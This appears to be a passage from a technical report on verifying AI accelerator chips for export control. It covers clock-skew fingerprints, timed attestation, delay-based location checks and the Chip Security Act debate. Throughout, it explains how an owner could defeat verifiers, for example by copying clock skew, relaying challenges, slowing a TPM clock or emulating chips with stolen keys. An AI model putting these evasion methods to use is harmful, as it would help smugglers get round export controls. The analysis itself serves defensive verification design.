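*Shape of the Cloak* (Ying, Sagong and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical model of when these attacks succeed. For the original detector, the outcome depends mainly on the first batch after the impostor takes over. Later batches look normal because the detector compares each one with the batch before it, which also came from the impostor. If the first batch's error is more than κ + Γ standard deviations, the detector raises the alarm immediately, and if it is less than κ, the alarm never comes. Between these values, the alarm may come a few batches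 later. The model's predicted success curves differed from the experimental ones by 3.0% on average for the original detector and 5.7% for the improved one.

A verifier of AI chips could make the same mistake by comparing each reading only with recent ones. An owner could take a chip offline, replace its oscillator and bring it back, and the verifier would soon treat the new skew as normal. The verifier should keep the chip's original skew on record and compare new readings with that as well.

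Researchers have continued to propose detectors based on skew, such as *ClockIDS*, which builds a fingerprint of each control unit from its skew and aims to detect masquerade attacks and identify their source. Any detector that relies only on arrival times is vulnerable to cloaking. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025), a survey, lists cloaking as an established type of attack, along with a "hill-climbing" attack on systems that build a fingerprint from several messages. Other detectors recognise control units by the voltages they produce on the network. Ying and colleagues consider physical signals harder to imitate than message timing, but warn that the extra wires these detectors need may give attackers new ways in.

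### Copying the skew of a wireless access point

Timestamps in the messages do not solve the problem if the impostor can write the timestamps. A Wi-Fi access point broadcasts a short message called a beacon about ten times a second, and each beacon contains a reading of the access point's clock in microseconds. Researchers had proposed using the skew of these readings to recognise a fake access point that copies a real one's name and address. They argued that an attacker could not forge the skew, because correcting each timestamp would take a variable amount of time and leave visible errors.

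*On the Reliability of Wireless Fingerprinting using Clock Skews* (Arackaparambil, Bratus and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack that needs no such correction. When a computer joins a Wi-Fi network, its wireless card keeps its clock synchronised with the access point's beacons. Some cards can act as an access point at the same time, using the same clock. The researchers modified the card's driver so that it joined the real network while broadcasting a fake one. The fake beacons had the same skew as the real ones because the card was continually copying the real access point's clock.

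In four comparisons, the real access point's skew was between 16.79 and 16.82 ppm and the fake one's between 16.69 and 16.78. The two differed by at most 0.13 ppm in any comparison. The attack also worked through an intermediate access point, which let the fake one operate farther away or on another channel. In that setup, the skews differed by up to 1.1 ppm.

The copied clock was less smooth than the original because the card corrected it in small jumps. Arackaparambil and colleagues measured this as jitter, the average change in offset from one beacon to the next. With beacons 25 milliseconds apart, the jitter was 0.5 microseconds for the real access point and 3.1 for the fake. With beacons 200 milliseconds apart, it was 3.4 and 3.9, much harder to tell apart. The researchers therefore recommend sending beacons as often as possible and checking the jitter as well as the skew. However, the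 jitter check exposes only attackers who synchronise their clocks clumsily.

### Why the chip has to read and sign its own clock

An impostor could imitate both the control unit and the access point because the observer relied on something the impostor controlled, either the time a message was sent or the timestamp inside it. An accelerator's owner has the same control over reports that pass through the server. The skew in the reports' arrival times can help find faults in machines whose owners are honest, but an owner who has measured it once can reproduce it.

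The evidence is much stronger if the protected part of the chip reads a counter driven directly by the oscillator and signs the value together with the verifier's nonce. The owner can then delay the report but can't choose the reading. The chip must also prevent software from adjusting the counter's rate, which software can do on a TPM.

Signing does not protect the oscillator. The owner could still replace it with a programmable clock source set to the same frequency, and the chip would sign unaltered readings from that source. To match a 24 MHz oscillator to within 0.1 ppm, the source would have to be accurate to 2.4 Hz.

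A verifier might detect a source with a constant frequency, because a real crystal's rate changes with its temperature. But the owner could use Graham's method to learn how the original crystal responds to heat, and program the source to respond the same way. Najafi and Wei's corrections were accurate to 0.1 or 0.2 ppm on a server, so a verifier who used a similar model might not notice the difference. A manufacturer could make the oscillator harder to replace by sealing it inside the chip's package, because the owner would then have to open the package without damaging the chip.

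## Whether clock data can reveal emulation

An owner who copies a chip's signing key could have an ordinary server answer the verifier's challenges while the chip runs elsewhere. The signatures would still be valid, so the verifier would need some other sign that the chip is missing. Clock readings may provide one, depending on what is answering in the chip's place.

An emulator is a program that imitates the chip, in this case by signing with the stolen key. It can report any time. Its author would probably have it read the server's clock and add an invented skew. Without the added skew, the readings will show the server's own skew, or almost none if the server corrects its clock over the network.

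The owner could also put a hypervisor between a genuine chip and the verifier. The hypervisor can shift or rescale the time that software in a virtual machine reads. But if the chip reads and signs its own counter, the hypervisor can only delay the report.

The owner could also forward the challenge to another genuine chip. The readings would then show a real crystal's response to heat, but the crystal would be in a different chip. The verifier will detect this only if it has a record of the original chip's skew or if forwarding takes noticeably long.

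### Simulated computers on one machine

In 2004, Kohno and colleagues tested whether clock skew could expose simulated computers. They used honeyd, a program that imitates many computers on one machine to attract intruders, to simulate 100 Linux and 100 Windows XP computers. Two standard tools for recognising operating systems could not distinguish these from real computers, but clock data could. All 200 had a TCP timestamp skew of about zero, and their system clocks all ran fast by about the same amount. Small irregularities in the timestamps also appeared at the same moments in all the computers with the same operating system. The 69 real PCs in the university computer room had shown no such pattern.

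After Kohno and colleagues told honeyd's author what they had found, version 1.0 gave each simulated computer a random skew in its TCP timestamps. But the system clocks still moved together and ran too fast by several orders of magnitude. In the first version, the simulated Windows timestamps also advanced only twice a second, while those of the real Windows XP machines advanced ten times a second. A verifier may catch an emulator through errors like these, but the emulator's author can correct them once they become known.

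The researchers then ran five virtual machines on one computer with VMware Workstation. Over two hours, the virtual machines' clocks were more than 400 ppm off, and their rates kept changing. This is probably because operating systems of the time kept time by counting timer interrupts, which a busy hypervisor delivers late or in bunches.

Newer virtual machines, such as those in Google Cloud Run, can read a counter that runs at the server's rate, which should remove most of the unsteadiness in their clock skew. A small, steady skew therefore no longer rules out virtualisation. A large, unsteady skew is still suspicious, because a hypervisor can intercept each reading of the counter or change its apparent rate.

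### The shared-clock test

To find out whether two chips use the same clock, a verifier can subtract one clock's offset from the other's:

D(t) = θ₁(t) − θ₂(t)

If one oscillator drives both clocks, the difference D between their readings stays constant apart from measurement errors. If the clocks run on separate crystals whose skews differ by 5 ppm, D changes by 0.43 seconds a day. Even if the skews are equal, D will usually change when the room warms up, because the crystals respond differently to heat.

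Many chips are very unlikely to all have matching clock skews by coincidence. If two machines have a 1 in 64 chance of matching to within 1 ppm, the chance that ten machines all match is (1/64)⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Network time correction makes coincidences much more common. Among the computers that Polčák and Franková monitored, the chance that ten picked at random would all have a skew within 1 ppm of zero is about 1 in 42,000. The verifier should therefore compare uncorrected counters.

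Devices in an AI server may share a clock without any tampering. PCI Express, the usual connection between accelerators and the rest of a server, allows a board to supply one 100 MHz reference clock to several devices. The counter that a chip signs may run from that reference or from a separate crystal, so the verifier has to check the board's documentation, or measure some servers it trusts, before it can interpret matching clock skew.

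Knowing the layout also makes the test more useful. If the eight accelerators on a board share a reference clock, their clocks should agree, and a chip whose clock differs is probably not on that board. A fleet of 10,000 such chips should have about 1,250 separate reference clocks. If they all appear to share one, emulation is a likely explanation.

However, the emulator's author can defeat the test by giving each emulated board its own skew and response to temperature. The test is good at catching carelessly written emulators, but passing it is weak evidence that the chips are real.

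### Fingerprints from execution time

A device can also be recognised by how it carries out a computation. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, wanted to make AI models unusable on unauthorised hardware. One of their methods counts the clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly and uses the count as part of a key. These are their results, converted from hexadecimal:

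| GPU | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Tesla P100 | 465,152 to 465,183 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 467,200 to 467,967 |
| RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000 | 301,657 |
| RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 | 309,338 |
| A100 | 307,289 |
| GH200 | 292,988 |

The RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 have the same count because they use the same chip design. The count also doesn't depend on the oscillator's skew, since a fast oscillator speeds up the additions and the cycle counter equally. This fingerprint can therefore distinguish an A100 from an RTX 3090 but not from another A100. An emulator can report 307,289. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locking methods provides security on its own.

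In *CPU-Auth*, Swift (2024) tries to recognise individual computers. A web page alternates between heavy computation and pauses, which makes the processor change its frequency. Meanwhile, the page repeatedly times a fixed task that takes about 10 milliseconds. The series of times depends on how the processor adjusts its frequency, which varies with manufacturing differences and heat.

Swift collected more than 50,000 series, but only 225 devices provided at least two. The best of three neural networks judged whether two series came from the same device with 95% accuracy, but that figure may be based on only 40 of the 9,448 validation pairs. All three networks' scores are exactly what 40 pairs would produce, and 40 pairs are left over when 9,448 are divided into batches of 64, the size Swift used. If the scores come from that last batch, the best network judged 38 of the 40 pairs correctly,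 and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 99%.

Swift leaves to later work the testing of devices of the same model and the measurement of how heat and time affect the fingerprint. An attacker can also record a genuine series and replay it. Verifying identical accelerators would require solving all of these problems.

### What an emulator cannot fake

The main objection to using reported time as evidence of a real chip is that an emulator holding the key can report any time or cycle count. But it cannot return the result of a computation before its hardware has finished it. A verifier can therefore set an unpredictable task, measure the wait on its own clock, and reject an answer that takes longer than a genuine chip would need.

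Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, used a timed challenge in 2005 to check whether malicious software had altered a program on a PC. The test has four steps:

1. The verifier records the time t₁ and sends a nonce.
2. The program uses the nonce to compute a checksum over its own code, reading memory in an unpredictable order.
3. The PC returns the checksum, and the verifier records the time t₂.
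4. The verifier rejects the answer if the checksum is wrong or t₂ − t₁ is above a limit.

An attacker who has altered the program can store a clean copy elsewhere in memory and compute the checksum over that. But the checksum also includes the memory addresses from which the program runs and reads its data, and faking these takes extra instructions. The program repeats its loop often enough for the extra time to become measurable. If the processor runs at c cycles per second, the attacker can save a seconds elsewhere, and the attack costs o extra cycles per loop, the number of loops has to be more than

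ca / o

The test PC ran at 2.8 billion cycles per second (c). The attacker could save at most 0.2516 milliseconds, nearly all of it network delay, and the fastest attack added 0.6 cycles per loop. The added delay would therefore exceed the saving after about 1.2 million loops, and Seshadri and colleagues used 2.5 million. The genuine program took about 49 milliseconds, and the attack added about half a millisecond, or 1%.

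In two-hour tests at each of two places on a local network, the attack always took too long. At one place, 5 of 60 honest answers were also late because the researchers had underestimated the network delay.

### Objections to timing software alone

Seshadri and colleagues assumed that the verifier had an exact description of the hardware, that nobody had overclocked the processor, and that the PC could not offload work to a faster machine. These assumptions are reasonable for malicious software on somebody else's PC, but a chip's owner can break them all. Because the margin is only 1%, running the processor 1% faster would hide the attack.

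The researchers also could not prove that their code was the fastest possible. In some places they could insert instructions without slowing it down, and an attacker could do the same.

The blog post *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005) objected that VMware's hypervisor already showed the system to be vulnerable, and that the researchers had dismissed this because of unfounded assumptions about hypervisors. A hypervisor lets most ordinary instructions run directly on the processor, so a program in a virtual machine can run at nearly full speed. Passing a timed test is therefore weak evidence against virtualisation unless the task includes operations that the hypervisor slows down.

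In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues built a similar system for Windows in 2012. Citing earlier work, they expected malicious hypervisors to cause detectable delays, but their system did not deal with attackers who used the processor's virtualisation features.

In tests on 31 identical office PCs across ten network links, the verifier could separate machines under a simpler attack from honest ones. Each test took about 111 milliseconds, and the attack added only 1.7%, or just under 2 milliseconds. A time limit learned from one PC also worked for the others. No honest PC exceeded another's limits more than twice in a row, so an alarm after three consecutive results over the limit would have caused no false alarms in these data.

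An attacker can also restore the original program before each test and alter it again afterwards, so a correct answer given on time is evidence only about the program's state during the test. Kovah and colleagues built such an attack against their own system, and it escaped detection.

### Timing with a TPM, and help from another machine

Over the internet, varying delays can hide a small slowdown. If an attack slows the computation by a fraction f and network delays vary by J seconds, the computation has to last longer than

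J / f

With f = 1.7% and J = 20 milliseconds, that is about 1.2 seconds. Kovah and colleagues wanted tests of about a tenth of a second, because their program took over the PC while it ran and users would notice a longer interruption.

A TPM in the same machine can avoid the network delay by signing a reading of its tick counter before and after the computation. Other researchers had proposed this, and Kovah and colleagues were the first to build and test it. The whole process took 1.3 seconds, of which the computation took only about 0.1 seconds. TPMs of the same model also counted different numbers of ticks for the same work, so the verifier would have to measure each machine beforehand. The owner of a machine with a current TPM can also slow the TPM's clock by up to about 15%, more than enough to hide a 1.7% slowdown.

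Neither method reliably detects help from another machine. When one of the office PCs forwarded its challenge to an identical PC nearby, the answer took 1.6 milliseconds longer. The average TPM count rose only from 844.25 to 844.87 ticks, too little to detect. A slower laptop normally needed 128 milliseconds to answer, but only 111 milliseconds when it forwarded the challenge to the faster PC, so an attacker could wait another 17 milliseconds to make the timing look normal.

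*Catching the Cuckoo* (2017) describes a way to detect a forwarded TPM challenge. In the attack, an impostor machine sends the user's request over a fast data link to a genuine TPM elsewhere, which signs a good report. The user's smart card checks how many TPM ticks the answers take, and slow answers may reveal the link. Experiments showed that this could work at practical link speeds. Forwarding within a data centre would be harder to detect because the data travels a shorter distance.

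### Timed challenges for accelerators

In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of test to an AI accelerator, Nvidia's A100. The verifier, an enclave on the same server, sends a separate challenge to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors. The checksum program uses every multiprocessor and nearly every register, so that an attacker's code cannot run without slowing the test.

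| Version of the test | GPU time | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time for an AMD server to compute the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.494 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Basic, with one instruction added by an attacker | 0.498 s | 98% | 21.6 s |
| Self-modifying code | 0.131 s | 75% | 10.0 s |
| Self-modifying code with an inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

The time limit for the basic version was 0.4964 seconds, which an honest GPU would exceed about once in 200 tests. With one added instruction, the fastest time was 0.4966 seconds, so the test detected the change by a margin of only 0.2 milliseconds.

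An attacker could defeat the basic version by running altered code in one part of memory and computing the checksum over a clean copy in another. Self-modifying code prevents this by rewriting some of its own instructions according to the current checksum. It also slowed the GPU to 75% of its peak speed, leaving idle capacity that an attacker might use. Adding an inner loop restored full speed, but the verifier then needed more than eight minutes to compute the expected answer.

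Speed also depended on expert tuning. The hand-built machine code ran around 230% faster than a version that Nvidia's tools had optimised. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the undocumented instruction format, and they suggest that GPU makers could design better tests.

Like Pioneer, SAGE requires the verifier to know the GPU's exact model and clock speed. It also trusts the GPU driver, which runs outside the enclave and under the owner's control. The owner may also be able to interfere with the enclave's timer. Slowing it by 0.3% would be enough to bring the average attacked run back under the limit.

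These weaknesses matter much less for detecting an emulator that runs on ordinary processors. To check an answer, the verifier has to compute the same checksum on a CPU, which amounts to emulating the GPU's work. In the basic test, the two-processor AMD server took 44 times as long as the A100, and an Intel server took about 200 times as long. Better software might narrow the gap, but the verifier would no longer need to detect differences of less than 1%. It could run the test over the internet, time it on its own clock, and allow a second for network delay.

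The owner could still spread the work over many servers. Each multiprocessor has its own challenge, so about 44 of the AMD servers could probably match one A100. One long chain of steps would be impossible to divide, but an ordinary processor usually completes such a chain faster than an accelerator does. The test therefore has to use work that the accelerator can do in parallel, which is easier to divide among servers.

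The owner could also use real accelerators. An emulator with a stolen key can pass the task to any A100, then sign the result. To make this expensive, the verifier can challenge all the declared chips at the same moment. If n chips should each need T seconds but only m equally fast ones are available, the last answer cannot arrive before

nT / m

With 1,000 declared chips, 500 real ones and a half-second task, some answers will take at least a full second. The same calculation applies if a hypervisor divides one accelerator between two customers and presents it as two. The verifier would need six hours on the AMD server to compute 1,000 expected answers, but it can do this in advance because it chooses the challenges.

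Simultaneous tests measure the total computing power used to answer them, but they don't identify the chips that provide it. An owner could use one newer accelerator to answer for two older ones if it is at least twice as fast at the task. The verifier therefore also needs to know what other hardware the owner could be using.

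## Whether clock and delay data can reveal that a device was moved

Even if the verifier knows that a genuine chip is answering, the chip may no longer be where its owner declared it. Moving a chip usually changes the temperature around it, which affects its clock's skew. It also changes the chip's distance from the verifier, which affects how soon a reply can arrive and is much better evidence of a move than skew.

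### Skew as a thermometer

An observer who tracks a clock's skew can detect when the machine warms up or cools down. Murdoch (2006) used this in *Hot or Not* to attack Tor, a network that lets people run a website without revealing the server's internet address. An attacker who suspects a particular server hosts the site can download heavily from the site, then stop, and see whether the server's clock changes rate at the same times.

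Murdoch tested the attack on a private copy of the Tor network. One computer repeatedly downloaded a 10 MB file from the hidden site for two hours, then made no requests for the next two. Meanwhile, another computer requested timestamps directly from the server every one to two seconds. Murdoch removed the constant part of the skew with the same kind of bounding line that Kohno and colleagues used, then measured how the remaining slope changed.

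The load warmed the servers by only 1 to 1.5 °C, yet their skews clearly varied with the temperature, by about 0.3 ppm. In another experiment, a heavier load changed a computer's temperature by 5 °C and its skew by about 3 ppm, measured against a machine across the Atlantic. Murdoch also warmed a PC by 3 °C with an outside heat source and could still detect the change remotely. This confirmed that heat caused the skew changes, rather than a busy processor handling the timestamps late.

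One server's clock sped up as it warmed, although Murdoch had expected it to slow down. Without a record of how a particular clock responds to temperature, it is therefore unclear whether a change in its speed means the device got warmer or cooler.

Murdoch suggested that skew could also reveal a server's location. The time of the daily temperature peak would indicate the longitude, and the change in day length over the seasons would indicate the latitude. National holidays might also be visible, since the measurements were sensitive enough to show when somebody left open a door to a cooler corridor.

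This method was proposed as future work, and it would give only a rough position. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a one-hour error in local time would put the estimated position off by up to 1,670 km east or west. Moving a chip from Singapore to Chongqing would shift the daily peak by only about 11 minutes, because the two cities have nearly the same longitude. Day length varies by almost four hours over the year in Chongqing and by about nine minutes in Singapore, but the verifier would need months of readings to see the difference.

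Cooling in a data hall weakens the signal further by removing most of the daily and seasonal temperature cycle, so the largest remaining changes probably come from the machines' workloads. Murdoch cites a case in which a busy machine in a rack warmed its neighbour by 3 °C. A daily cycle in a chip's skew could therefore reflect the working hours of customers on another continent. Murdoch hoped to work out the outdoor temperature from how long the air conditioning ran in each cycle, but that requires a system that switches on and off rather than adjusting its power continuously.

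Suppose a chip's skew has changed by 3 ppm after two days offline. At the 1 ppm per °C that Najafi and Wei give as typical, its crystal is about 3 °C warmer or cooler than before. The owner may have shipped the chip abroad, but may also have moved it to a higher shelf in the same rack or replaced a fan, so the change doesn't show that the chip left the country. A move between countries causes no lasting change in skew if the crystal is equally warm in both places.

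Gravity also makes a clock's rate vary with altitude, but only by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁶ per metre, which is far too little to detect with a quartz clock.

### Distance from round-trip delay

A verifier can limit a chip's distance by measuring how long it takes to answer. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known location, sends a nonce at time t₁ and receives the signed reply at t₂. The signal has to travel both ways, at no more than the 200 km per millisecond of light in fibre, so the chip's distance is at most

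200 × (t₂ − t₁) / 2 km

with the times in milliseconds. A reply within 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 km of the landmark.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the landmark can do all the timing, so the chip needs no trusted clock. The landmark's clock doesn't have to be very accurate either. An error of 100 ppm over 5 milliseconds is half a microsecond, which changes the estimated distance by 50 metres.

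In an IAPS example based on measured network delays, a company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which excludes China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds each way, and the limit would be 4,848 km. The chip could then be in China, though the result would not prove it, and a regulator could investigate.

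A long delay is weak evidence of distance because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives average round trips of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

To prove that a chip has moved, a verifier needs delay measurements from two different times that place the chip within circles that do not overlap. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 1 millisecond on Monday, it is within 100 km of Singapore. If it answers a landmark in Hong Kong within 5 milliseconds on Friday, it is within 500 km of Hong Kong. The cities are about 2,600 km apart, so the chip, or at least its key, has moved. An owner who wants to hide the move would delay the reply to Hong Kong, but still couldn't reproduce the short delay to Singapore. IAPS suggests investigating any lasting change in a chip's usual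 delay, though a new network route can also cause one.

### Adding and removing delay

The owner can hold back replies, as in a delay attack on time synchronisation, but this only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. The added delay makes the chip fail the test if the owner has to show that it is in a permitted area. If the verifier instead has to show that the chip is in a forbidden area, the owner can avoid detection by delaying every reply.

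Some methods use the delays to calculate the chip's most likely position instead of a maximum distance. An owner can distort the result by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

The owner can't reduce the delay below the minimum travel time but can avoid detours, for example by leasing a private fibre. This works if the verifier based its limit on ordinary internet delays. IAPS estimates that a fibre between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

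A limit based on 200 km per millisecond already assumes a direct fibre, but a radio or laser link can carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A limit that no link can beat must use the higher speed, so a 5-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 750 km. In the Tokyo example, the radius grows from 933 to 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the verifier could no longer rule it out, even though the chip is in Tokyo. IAPS expects honest chips to fail the stricter limit often, perhaps in more than half of cases, though closer landmarks would help.

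### The time the chip takes to answer

The measured delay includes the chip's processing time, and each millisecond of processing adds 100 km to the circle's radius. The fastest TPM that Hamidy and colleagues tested took 30 milliseconds per signed reading, which would add 3,000 km. The slowest would make the circle cover the whole Earth.

The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracts 30 milliseconds and the owner can get a signature in 25, the chip may be 500 km farther away than the verifier calculates.

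The chip can avoid most of this uncertainty by doing the slow cryptography before the timed challenges. It signs once to set up a shared secret with the landmark, then answers each challenge with a short code computed from the secret. Computing the code can take microseconds. The landmark repeats the challenge and uses the shortest delay. An anonymous proposal also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests about 20 repetitions.

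According to that proposal, most accelerators cannot run the whole exchange themselves and need the server's processor to pass on their messages. The shared secret has to stay inside the accelerator, because if the server's processor had it, the owner could put the server near the landmark and the accelerator anywhere.

A chip could instead time the landmark's reply itself and report only that it is in a permitted area. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to protect the owner's privacy, but the result then depends on the chip's clock. If the owner ran that clock at half speed, a 10-millisecond round trip would appear to take 5 milliseconds, and a chip 1,000 km away would appear to be within 500 km.

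### Relays and copied keys

If a chip keeps its key secret, its owner cannot make it appear closer to a landmark by relaying the challenge through a nearby proxy. The proxy receives the challenge almost immediately, but it still has to forward it to the distant chip and wait for the answer. A proxy with a copy of the key could answer by itself, and the landmark would then measure the distance to the proxy instead of the chip.

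In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognising GPUs by their physical differences, and their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, combined a GPU fingerprint with delay measurements on rented machines. To locate a server with an Nvidia B200, they measured its delay from 169 public measurement points around the world. The round trip from the nearest point took 0.79 milliseconds, which placed the server within 79 km of it. Together, the measurements placed the server within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 other sites tested. For an older V100, with no usable measurement point as close, the figure was 270 km. The researchers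 discarded one point from the B200 test because its delay was too short for its registered location, which shows that a verifier needs to be sure where its measurement points are.

The fingerprint was a map of how long different parts of the GPU took to read memory. Alpay and Alpay argue that it prevents relaying because a proxy's GPU would produce a different map. However, the timed replies in the B200 test came from an open network port, while the GPU made the map in a separate computation. An owner could put a proxy behind the port and run the computation on the GPU elsewhere. The certificate hashes the two results together, but that does not prove they came from the same place.

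### Nvidia's software and the H100 tests

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025. It described the software as an optional service that customers install themselves and that can read data from their GPUs but not change how they work. It also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates a chip's location using the GPU's security features and the communication delay to Nvidia's servers. The estimate is reportedly about as accurate as one based on an internet address.

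The service, called Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. Nvidia's description of the release lists inventory, health monitoring and signed integrity checks, which run daily or on demand, but does not mention locating chips by delay. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H100. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Because the tool is optional, it can help an honest owner keep track of chips, but a smuggler can leave it uninstalled.

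Researchers have also tried delay-based checks on the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a demonstration used Google Cloud Run servers, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the H100 prototype rudimentary, and neither source gives its accuracy. Google's parent company, Alphabet, may already do something similar at scale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two Reuters sources who said that the company tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft.

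Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China.

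According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's version of the bill lets the Commerce Department choose between delay measurements and other methods, such as periodic inspections. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, when it was one of three chip bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package.

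The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The delay measurements and the H100 prototype support Foster's view that tracking is basically feasible, but they don't show how often a worldwide system would wrongly flag honest owners.

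A second objection, made by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that compulsory location checks would create new weaknesses in the chips. The Taipei Times (2025) quoted Nvidia as saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Supporters reply that a chip can answer a timed challenge without giving anyone remote control over it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the check as a software update to security features the chips already have. These replies answer the claim about backdoors, but any new code that handles network messages can contain flaws. The objection would be stronger against a system that also disabled chips found in the wrong place.

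Tracking could also put off foreign buyers. John Villasenor told Marketplace (2025) that many would be uncomfortable with the surveillance and that restricting access to American AI encourages countries such as China to invest in their own. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the checks would give only a general, country-level location. The B200 result shows that a dense network of landmarks can be considerably more precise, so whether the checks reveal only the country depends on how the system is built.

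The checks may also miss a lot of smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that they would produce useful leads at a feasible cost but have significant shortcomings, and recommends following up the leads with physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to the checks, so the system would miss diversion during shipping, when much smuggling takes place.

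Delay checks could make inspections harder to deceive too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, with the original labels and serial numbers, after sending the real servers to China. A copy without a working chip could not sign a challenge. If it secretly forwarded the challenge to the real server, requiring an authenticated reply within 1 millisecond would expose the relay if the real chip were more than 150 km away, even over the fastest possible link.

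## Whether clock data can reveal that a device was switched off or paused

A chip that stops answering challenges may be on its way abroad, or its owner may have switched it off to replace a fan. When the chip answers again, the verifier can compare the time the chip's clocks counted during the silence with the time that actually passed. How much this reveals depends on the clock, because some clocks keep running without mains power, while others stop, restart from zero or return to an earlier value.

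### What each clock does

A machine can be off, or it can be asleep, with most of its parts unpowered but its memory intact. A hypervisor can also pause a virtual machine, or save a snapshot of its memory and processor state. Loading the snapshot later restores the virtual machine to the state it was in when the snapshot was saved.

| Clock | Power-off | Sleep | Paused virtual machine | Restored snapshot |
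|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed real-time clock | Keeps running | Keeps running | The physical clock keeps running, but a simulated one may stop | The physical clock keeps running, but a simulated one may return to the old date |
| Uptime counter | Starts again from zero | May or may not include the time asleep | Stops, unless the hypervisor adds the missing time | Returns to the saved value, unless the hypervisor corrects it |
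| TPM clock | Normally stops, and the reset count rises at the next start | Runs only if the TPM keeps its power, and the restart count rises on waking | A TPM chip keeps counting, but a software TPM may stop | A TPM chip keeps counting, but a software TPM may return to its saved values, including both counts |
| Timestamp counter | Starts again from zero | May stop or lose its value | The processor's counter keeps running, but the hypervisor can hide the pause with an offset | The hypervisor can make the counter continue from the saved value |

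The timestamp counter can stop even while the machine is on. Amsden (2010), in *Timekeeping Virtualization for X86-Based Architectures*, warns that on some processors it stops in deep idle states. A signal that slows an overheating processor can also stop the counter, typically without leaving any sign. The counter generally keeps running during idle states on newer processors, but a gap on an older machine may only mean that the processor was idle.

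Software inside a virtual machine cannot easily detect a pause. Thomas Gleixner, who maintains Linux's timekeeping code, points out that the hypervisor can stop a virtual machine between any two instructions and resume it without giving it any information about the pause. Afterwards, the virtual machine's clocks may be behind by the length of the pause, or the hypervisor may have moved them forward.

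Developers of QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, debated whether a virtual machine's clock should stop during downtime in the mailing-list thread *Should QEMU (accel=kvm) kvm-clock/guest_tsc stop counting during downtime blackout?* Code posted there saves the real time along with the virtual machine's clock, so the hypervisor can add back the missing time. A legitimate pause may therefore or may not leave a gap, depending on the hypervisor's settings. The owner usually controls those settings, so a verifier gets better evidence from a clock that the hypervisor cannot adjust.

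### Comparing uptime with outside time

Suppose reports arrive at times t₁ and t₂ by the verifier's clock and contain uptimes u₁ and u₂. The missing time is

(t₂ − t₁) − (u₂ − u₁)

If the reports arrive 24 hours apart with uptimes of 100 and 121 hours, the uptime count is three hours short. A clock that is 20 ppm slow loses only 1.7 seconds in a day. Rounding to whole seconds can add at most one more second, and network delays usually add less than that. These errors therefore leave almost all of the three-hour gap unexplained.

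A restart cannot explain this, because it would have reset the uptime to zero and the second report would have shown less than 24 hours. The machine may have slept, a hypervisor may have paused it, or its clock may have run 12.5% slow.

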